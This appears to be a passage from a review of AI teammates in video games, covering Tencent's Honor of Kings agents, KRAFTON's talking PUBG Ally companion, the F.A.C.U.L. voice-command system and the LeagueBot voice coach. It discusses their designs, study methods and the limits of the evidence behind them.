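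Designers can reduce the number of wins lost by making the agents help only when the team is doing well. In simulated matches, agents estimated the team's position and concentrated on winning whenever the estimate fell below a threshold. A higher threshold led to more wins and less help. This seems a sensible compromise, although players may want help most when they are losing.

People preferred the new agents to Wukong. Weaker players' average rating of their gaming experience rose from 2.40 to 4.01, and top players' rose from 3.06 to 4.22. People won no more often with the new agents, so winning cannot explain the higher ratings. One top player said, "The agent frequently helps me do what I want to do".

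The scale also defined a rating of 3 as close to playing with human teammates. Nobody in the experiment had a human teammate, so participants were comparing the agents with their memories of other matches. Taken literally, their ratings mean that they found the new agents better than human teammates and Wukong about the same or worse.

### What participants knew about their teammates

Participants in both studies knew from the consent forms that their teammates and opponents would be AI agents. Because they knew this about every type of agent, it cannot explain why they preferred one type to another, but it may have raised or lowered all the ratings.

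The researchers did not tell participants which type of agent they had in each match, but this was often easy to guess. A teammate that never sent or responded to a signal was obviously not a selector agent. The 2023 consent form had also told participants that agents would send them signals, so the silent agents did not behave as participants had been led to expect.

The 2024 form created a similar problem with its promise that agent teammates would "assist you in achieving your individual goals". The instructions also explained what those goals were. People then spent about half their matches with Wukong agents, which had not been trained to help in this way, and some participants said these agents left them feeling "isolated and undervalued". The difference in ratings may therefore partly reflect disappointment. A form that described the teammates only as AI would have made the test fairer.

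The form also asked people to win as often as they could, and the researchers paid $5 a match plus $2 for a win. People lost slightly more often with the new agents, which should have made those agents less appealing. But the extra losses cost them only about 9 cents a match, so they gave up very little money for a more enjoyable teammate.

### Evidence from outside Tencent

Tencent's researchers designed both systems, tested them in their company's game and recruited players through the game's provider. Their 2023 paper describes Tencent, their employer, as a "third-party organization" when explaining who carried out the ethics review. The researchers also chose which agents to compare and which questions to ask, though none of this means the results are wrong.

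No outside group appears to have repeated either test with people. The 2024 researchers published their code, but one stage of their training took 40 hours on 288 graphics processors and 49,600 processor cores, which few universities could afford. General-purpose AI is not yet a cheap substitute for specially trained agents. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents that play League of Legends by looking at the screen, and the best one completed nine of 36 short tasks.

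The best independent support for training agents to consider people comes from a much simpler game. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, a person and an agent collected moving targets for a shared score. An agent that ignored the person's intentions scored the most points individually, but people chose it in 20 to 23 per cent of comparisons with other agents. They chose a more considerate agent, called Omit, 62 to 65 per cent of the time, although the team scored about as much with either agent.

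People in that game preferred agents that kept the two players' scores close, and neither player's score alone clearly predicted their choice. This suggests that people want to contribute, which may also be why they liked the new agents in Honor of Kings. The same preference suggests that an agent that gave a person nearly all the kills might be less popular than one that shared them, though people minded a gap in scores less when they were ahead of the agent than when they were behind.

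Siu and colleagues also argue that the rewards for training a collaborative AI should match its human teammates' preferences. They look for objective measures that could stand in for those preferences, since asking people during training is impractical. Tencent's researchers used game statistics for this purpose but applied the same four goals to everyone, so a player who wants only to win would presumably be better off with Wukong.

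*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) offers indirect support for commands. It describes an agent with one part that chooses tasks a person would recognise and another that carries them out, much like Tencent's division between choosing a command and following it. When paired with people, the agent did at least 18 per cent better than earlier agents, although it exchanged no commands with its partners. Some of the benefit of meta-commands may therefore come from getting agents to plan in units that people also use.

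Researchers have also begun to replace fixed signals with ordinary language, partly because commands such as "attack" often don't specify a target, as Liu argues in *F.A.C.U.L* (2025). In *Adaptive Command* (2025), StarCraft II players gave an AI instructions in their own words. Novices and intermediate players rated it highly, but experts rated it lower. Tencent's top players, by contrast, liked the selector agents slightly more than weaker players did. This may be because Tencent's agents could turn down a poor command and suggest a better one, and played well enough that even an expert could find their suggestions useful.

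## Teammates that talk: PUBG Ally, F.A.C.U.L. and LeagueBot

People in the Honor of Kings experiments could signal a place on the map but could not explain what they wanted an agent to do there. Speech allows much more precise requests. From 17 June to 1 July 2026, KRAFTON, the South Korean company behind PUBG: Battlegrounds, let the public try PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that talks with its human partner.

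KRAFTON introduced this teammate, a character named Ella, openly as an AI, whereas the AI opponents in ordinary PUBG matches are unlabelled. GamesBeat noted that human strangers in a battle royale often go off on their own and leave their companions exposed. An AI that stays close may therefore compare well with a random human partner, even if it isn't especially clever.

In the test mode, Ally Duo, each person was paired with Ally and, according to TechRadar, played against other pairs of one person and one AI. As in the Dota 2 match between two mixed teams, the overall win rate can't show how good a teammate the AI is, because both sides have it.

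### A fast layer and a slow one

Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son of KRAFTON explained the design in an interview with NVIDIA, the chipmaker that supplied much of the underlying software. A language model interprets what the person says, decides what to do about it and writes Ally's replies. A behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that the game runs through many times a second, handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, so aiming never has to wait for the language model. KRAFTON calls the behaviour tree System 1 and the language model System 2, after the psychological distinction between quick, instinctive responses and slower reasoning.

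The language model is tiny by current standards, with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). KRAFTON had also tried models on remote servers, but network delay and computing time often made replies too slow for a conversation during a match. It therefore ran a small model on the player's own graphics card, which also has to draw the game. According to NVIDIA, the card needed at least 8 gigabytes of memory, so some players could not take part.

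KRAFTON simplified the task by limiting Ally to one map, Sanhok, and a fixed list of items. The list distinguished items Ally could use from those it could only recognise and those that did not exist in the mode. A larger "teacher" model received a written description of this limited setting and produced examples of good responses, including when to look something up. The small model then learned from these examples.

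### One request, from the microphone to the rifle

Suppose a player asks Ally to find a Beryl, one of PUBG's rifles, while the pair are searching a building. This invented example follows the design that Kim and Son describe:

1. Speech recognition turns the request into text.
2. The language model uses a tool that fetches facts from the game and returns them as plain sentences. It learns that there is a Beryl in the next room. Other tools could tell it about Ally's health and ammunition, its teammate or any fighting nearby.
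3. The model produces a spoken reply, "There's one next door, I'll get it", and a separate instruction to fetch the rifle.
4. A text-to-speech program voices the reply while the behaviour tree steers Ally into the next room.
5. An enemy comes through the door. The behaviour tree starts shooting without consulting the language model. The attack can also prompt the language model to run again, so that Ally can warn its partner.

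Ally can also remember requests between matches. Its long-term memory includes the player's name, favourite weapons, usual landing places and earlier matches together. Kim and Son mention a playtester who asked for a Beryl rifle in the first match and found that Ally looked for one unprompted from the next match onwards. This is one of the few cases in which an AI teammate visibly adapted to a particular person, but it is only an anecdote, and remembering a favourite rifle is much easier than learning how someone fights.

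### When Ally says one thing and does another

The language model generates Ally's speech and actions separately, so they can contradict each other from the start. Ally might say it will fetch a rifle when the model hasn't issued the instruction to do so. Even if the model does issue it, Ally may still be fighting when its partner expects the rifle, or another team may have taken it.

Such a contradiction could do more harm than silence, because players who would have to watch a silent teammate may instead rely on what a talking one promises. They might, for example, wait in the open for a rifle that it never brings.

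Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* lists preventing these conflicts among the difficulties of building Ally. KRAFTON ran automated tests to check whether Ally's speech matched its actions. It also trained the model to fetch current facts from the game instead of relying on what it had learned earlier in the conversation. That should make a statement about the rifle correct when Ally makes it, but the situation can still change a second later. Kim and Son gave no figures for how often contradictions remained.

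### Deciding what makes a good teammate

To choose between versions of Ally, KRAFTON first scored each one using a weighted sum of dialogue and action measurements. But testers ranked the versions in a significantly different order from the one predicted by the scores. KRAFTON then released several versions with each update and adjusted the weights to match what players cared about.

For example, suppose version A scores 90 for carrying out requests and 50 for conversation, while version B scores 70 and 80. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A gets 78 and B gets 73. If testers prefer B, the developers can make both weights 0.5, which gives A 70 and B 75. The new scores match the testers' preference, but only because the developers chose the weights to produce that result. To find out whether the score measures good teamwork, they would have to use it to predict how people will rank versions they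 have not yet tried.

KRAFTON rented internet cafes, where more than 1,000 players took part in about 40,000 matches, according to Inven Global. The PUBG Ally Team's system paper, *PUBG Ally* (2026), says nearly 39,000 sessions were used in training, as Luo and colleagues report. That would be almost 40 sessions per player on average, far more time with one AI teammate than people had in any of the laboratory experiments.

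The developers used surveys and written comments from live tests to learn which candidate models players preferred and to revise the criteria for judging later ones. Kim and Son advised other studios to start this cycle early and make it easy to repeat often, because a small internal team can't judge whether a companion feels like a good teammate. Asking people between versions also partly avoids the problem Siu and colleagues raised, that repeatedly asking them during training is impractical.

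### A survey without a comparison group

The best available measure of how much people liked Ally is the system paper's survey, in which the share of respondents willing to recommend it was 25.1 percentage points higher than the share unwilling to.

That is a favourable result, but the difference alone doesn't show how many people liked Ally. It would be the same if 55.1 per cent were willing and 30 per cent unwilling, or if 30.1 per cent were willing, 5 per cent unwilling and the rest undecided.

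The respondents had played with Ally, and there was no control group. We therefore can't tell whether they would have been just as willing to recommend a human stranger, or a silent bot that followed them and shared its ammunition. People who try a talking AI may also be more interested in the technology than most PUBG players. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that the system still needs controlled evidence. A suitable test would give some players Ally and others the same behaviour tree without the language model, to show what the talking contributes.

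### Not too good, and possibly not free

On 14 July, two weeks after the test, Seong Jun-sik, who heads KRAFTON's research on AI for games, told reporters that players dislike AI bots that play too well. 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, reports that KRAFTON is leaving open how able Ally will be, from merely filling an empty place to playing as well as a person.

As reported, Seong's remark came without data. People might dislike strong opponents because they get killed, but dislike strong teammates because they are left with little to do, even though those teammates help them win. The Honor of Kings players preferred agents that helped them shine over agents that won slightly more. This supports Seong's view only indirectly, because the preferred agents were still very strong, and players may mind a teammate's skill less than having little to do.

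Ally's language model currently reads text descriptions of the match instead of seeing it. The next stage is multimodal development, which would let Ally work with other kinds of information. On 29 July, KRAFTON's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, told investors that people had responded well to Ally's quality and to how fun it was. The company was working on an upgraded version and considering whether it could charge for it, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*.

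### F.A.C.U.L. and the order it isn't sure about

Other companies are also trying out spoken teamwork in shooters. Ubisoft, for example, revealed a prototype called Teammates in November 2025. The most detailed results come from F.A.C.U.L., which Tencent researchers built into the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. It concentrates on turning spoken orders into actions, whereas Ally is meant to provide company as well as help.

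Its main idea, as Liu describes it, is to have a small model interpret simple orders and pass doubtful ones to a larger model. The small model, BERT-FID, has about 104 million parameters. It splits an order into parts and identifies the action, the object and who should act. The larger model has 1.5 billion parameters, still fewer than Ally's.

This works only if the small model can tell when it is out of its depth. Ordinary training teaches a model to choose an answer but not to be unsure, so it may be confident about an order it was never built to handle. The researchers trained theirs on both kinds of order by minimising

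*E* − *λH*

Here *E* is the model's error on orders it should handle, *H* is its uncertainty about orders it should not handle, and *λ* sets how much *H* counts. Training therefore makes the model accurate on the first kind of order and as uncertain as possible about the second.

Suppose a player orders an AI teammate to throw something, and the choices are a grenade, smoke, food or water. For "throw a grenade", the model might give the grenade a probability of 94 per cent and each of the others 2 per cent. One choice is far more likely than the rest, so the system acts. For "throw him what he needs", a well-trained model should give each choice about 25 per cent. No choice stands out, so the system passes the order to the larger model.

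The larger model writes a short program that can include conditions. In one of Liu's examples, the player offers to open a door and tells a teammate to throw a grenade into the room. The program has to check that the door is open before the teammate throws the grenade, or it may bounce back at the team.

F.A.C.U.L. must then find the object the player means. It compares the player's words with labels and pictures of objects in the game, and considers each object's distance and direction. In Liu's illustration, the object that best matches the words scores 0.9 for similarity but only 0.1 for distance, because it is too far away. The system instead picks an object that scores 0.8 for both.

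### How well the orders worked

The researchers collected 2,550 orders from 100 game sessions and tried three versions of the system on them:

| Version | Orders interpreted correctly | Orders handled per second | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 73.9% | 2,050 | 599 milliseconds |
| Larger model only | 89.2% | 210 | 614 milliseconds |
| Small model, passing on doubtful orders | 87.2% | 916 | 613 milliseconds |

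The versions also differed in how they searched for objects, so the language models don't account for all of the differences.

Combining the models saved money, but the delay was practically the same in all three versions. The combined system could serve more than four times as many orders as the larger model alone, though it was 2 percentage points less accurate. The extra capacity matters to a publisher running the system for thousands of people at once, but a single player would notice only the slightly lower accuracy.

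The general approach looks sound, but the figures from a separate test of interpretation, without the search for objects, can't establish exactly how much the special training helped. The trained small model passed 402 orders to the larger model, and accuracy rose from 74.9 to 88.6 per cent, a gain of about 349 correct answers. That would mean that most of the orders it passed on were ones it would have got wrong. But a version without the training passed on only 229 orders and supposedly gained about 298 correct answers, which is impossible unless the researchers measured accuracy differently with and without the larger model.

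An accuracy of 87.2 per cent also means that players could expect around three mistakes per session, since sessions averaged about 25 orders. The right answers came from players' thumbs-ups on successful orders and annotators' corrections of failed ones. A player may approve an action that happens to work but differs from what they meant.

A smaller study asked 24 regular players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with three alternatives: a random human teammate, AI teammates controlled through a wheel of fixed commands, and playing alone. Players preferred F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates for enjoyment and for helping to win. F.A.C.U.L. did best for interaction, following orders and efficient teamwork, while the command wheel did worst on most questions.

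The result suggests that players who know both prefer speaking to choosing from a wheel. It doesn't show that F.A.C.U.L. is as good as a human teammate, because the researchers recruited people who had already used it. They also asked which option people preferred but did not measure how well the same people played with each.

### LeagueBot helps without playing

*LeagueBot* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2026) tested a voice assistant that talks beginners through League of Legends matches without controlling a character. It is a useful comparison with the other two systems, which play as teammates, because it provides conversation without the skill of an extra player.

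LeagueBot combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a synthetic voice. It received live data on the score, match progress, and the player's items, gold and abilities. Its instructions were to act like a supportive teammate, advising the player on what to buy or do and encouraging them when things went badly.

Six people tried an early version of LeagueBot, which sometimes started talking after a silence. This startled one of them during a fight, so the researchers made LeagueBot speak only in reply to the player. They also told it to put its main recommendation first, since a list of options read aloud makes the player wait until the end.

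The final analysis of the main experiment included 33 novices, with an average age of about 23. Each played one match with LeagueBot and one without, in random order. They could look up advice online in both, which makes the comparison fairer. Some of the novices had played for years, but none had much experience of ranked matches.

| | With LeagueBot | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental challenge | 4.58 | 5.26 | 0.002 |
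| Challenge of acting quickly and precisely | 5.50 | 6.08 | 0.003 |
| Challenge of making decisions | 4.44 | 4.50 | 0.862 |
| Tension | 3.61 | 4.08 | 0.043 |
| Enjoyment | 5.21 | 5.13 | 0.724 |

The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if LeagueBot had no effect. The reductions in mental challenge and in the challenge of acting quickly are fairly convincing for such a small group. The reduction in tension is less convincing, because the researchers tested five measures and one result in 20 will fall below 0.05 by chance.

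LeagueBot could not press any keys, so players had as much to do with their hands as before. The second result probably means the match felt less demanding because players had fewer other things to worry about. Their expectations may have helped too, since everyone knew which match included the assistant. In MARL-BattleGrounds, by contrast, the expert found playing beside agents harder work than playing against them. An assistant that only talks doesn't wander out of position or waste an ability, so the player has less to watch.

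The lighter load did not make the game more enjoyable on average or produce more wins. People won 47 per cent of matches with LeagueBot and 56 per cent without it, but there were so few matches that the true effect on the win rate could be anything from a large drop to a moderate rise. Lee and colleagues argue that because the results were similar, the changes in people's ratings can be attributed to LeagueBot rather than to how the matches went. The random order of the conditions supports that conclusion better than such an imprecise win rate does.

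Interviews help explain the lower tension. Seventeen people valued being able to ask questions without bothering anyone, and 16 mentioned encouragement. One novice who usually played with friends felt guilty about interrupting them with basic questions. Another asked LeagueBot why their teammates were sending them pings. It suggested possible reasons and told them not to take it to heart. An AI can therefore affect how people get on with their human teammates, even when those teammates don't know it is there.

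### What people say, and what they stop saying

People talk to these systems about different things. Liu's examples are mostly orders tied to a place, such as clearing the second floor or circling a truck. Ally's testers asked for weapons but also told it their names and personal details. LeagueBot's users asked what to buy, where to place a ward or whether to join a fight, and sometimes they wanted reassurance. Their conversations averaged 66 turns per match, though this probably counts LeagueBot's replies as well as their questions.

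The difference partly reflects what each system can do, since LeagueBot can't carry out an order to clear a building. It also affects how much a mistake matters. One participant complained that LeagueBot recommended an item that doesn't exist, but a player can check the shop and ignore advice like that. If F.A.C.U.L. misunderstands an order, a teammate may start running the wrong way before the player can correct the mistake.

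F.A.C.U.L. can acknowledge an order with a quick "Copy that", but this doesn't show the player how it interpreted the order. Repeating the target, as in "going behind the red truck", would take longer but would let the player correct a mistake before F.A.C.U.L. acted on it.

There is little evidence on how people change a request after it fails. They might repeat it more slowly, use simpler words, do the job themselves or give up. Liu's team recorded whether players approved of each response but did not report what they said next. The test orders came from people using a working version of F.A.C.U.L., who may already have learned to avoid phrases it misunderstood. If so, the 87.2 per cent accuracy partly reflects their adaptation, and a newcomer speaking freely might have less success.

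LeagueBot usually took a few seconds to answer, but one participant, who sometimes waited more than five, said they had stopped asking it questions when they had to fight. The delay meant they went without LeagueBot's help at moments when a novice might have needed it most. Counting the questions people ask would miss this, because the log doesn't record questions they decide not to ask.

F.A.C.U.L.'s average delay of 0.6 seconds is much shorter, and about as long as people in the Quake III tournament took to react to an opponent at close range. That figure appears to cover only interpreting an order already in text form, so saying the order and recognising the speech would add to the delay. Speech is therefore a poor way to request a split-second reaction, however fast the computer is. It is better suited to plans that will still make sense several seconds later, much like the 20-second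 commands in Honor of Kings.

Delay can also make a correct answer wrong. A person running at six metres a second covers 3.6 metres in 0.6 seconds and 30 metres in five seconds. By then, a different tree may be nearest, and a teammate who takes cover behind the tree the player meant may be on the wrong side of the fight.
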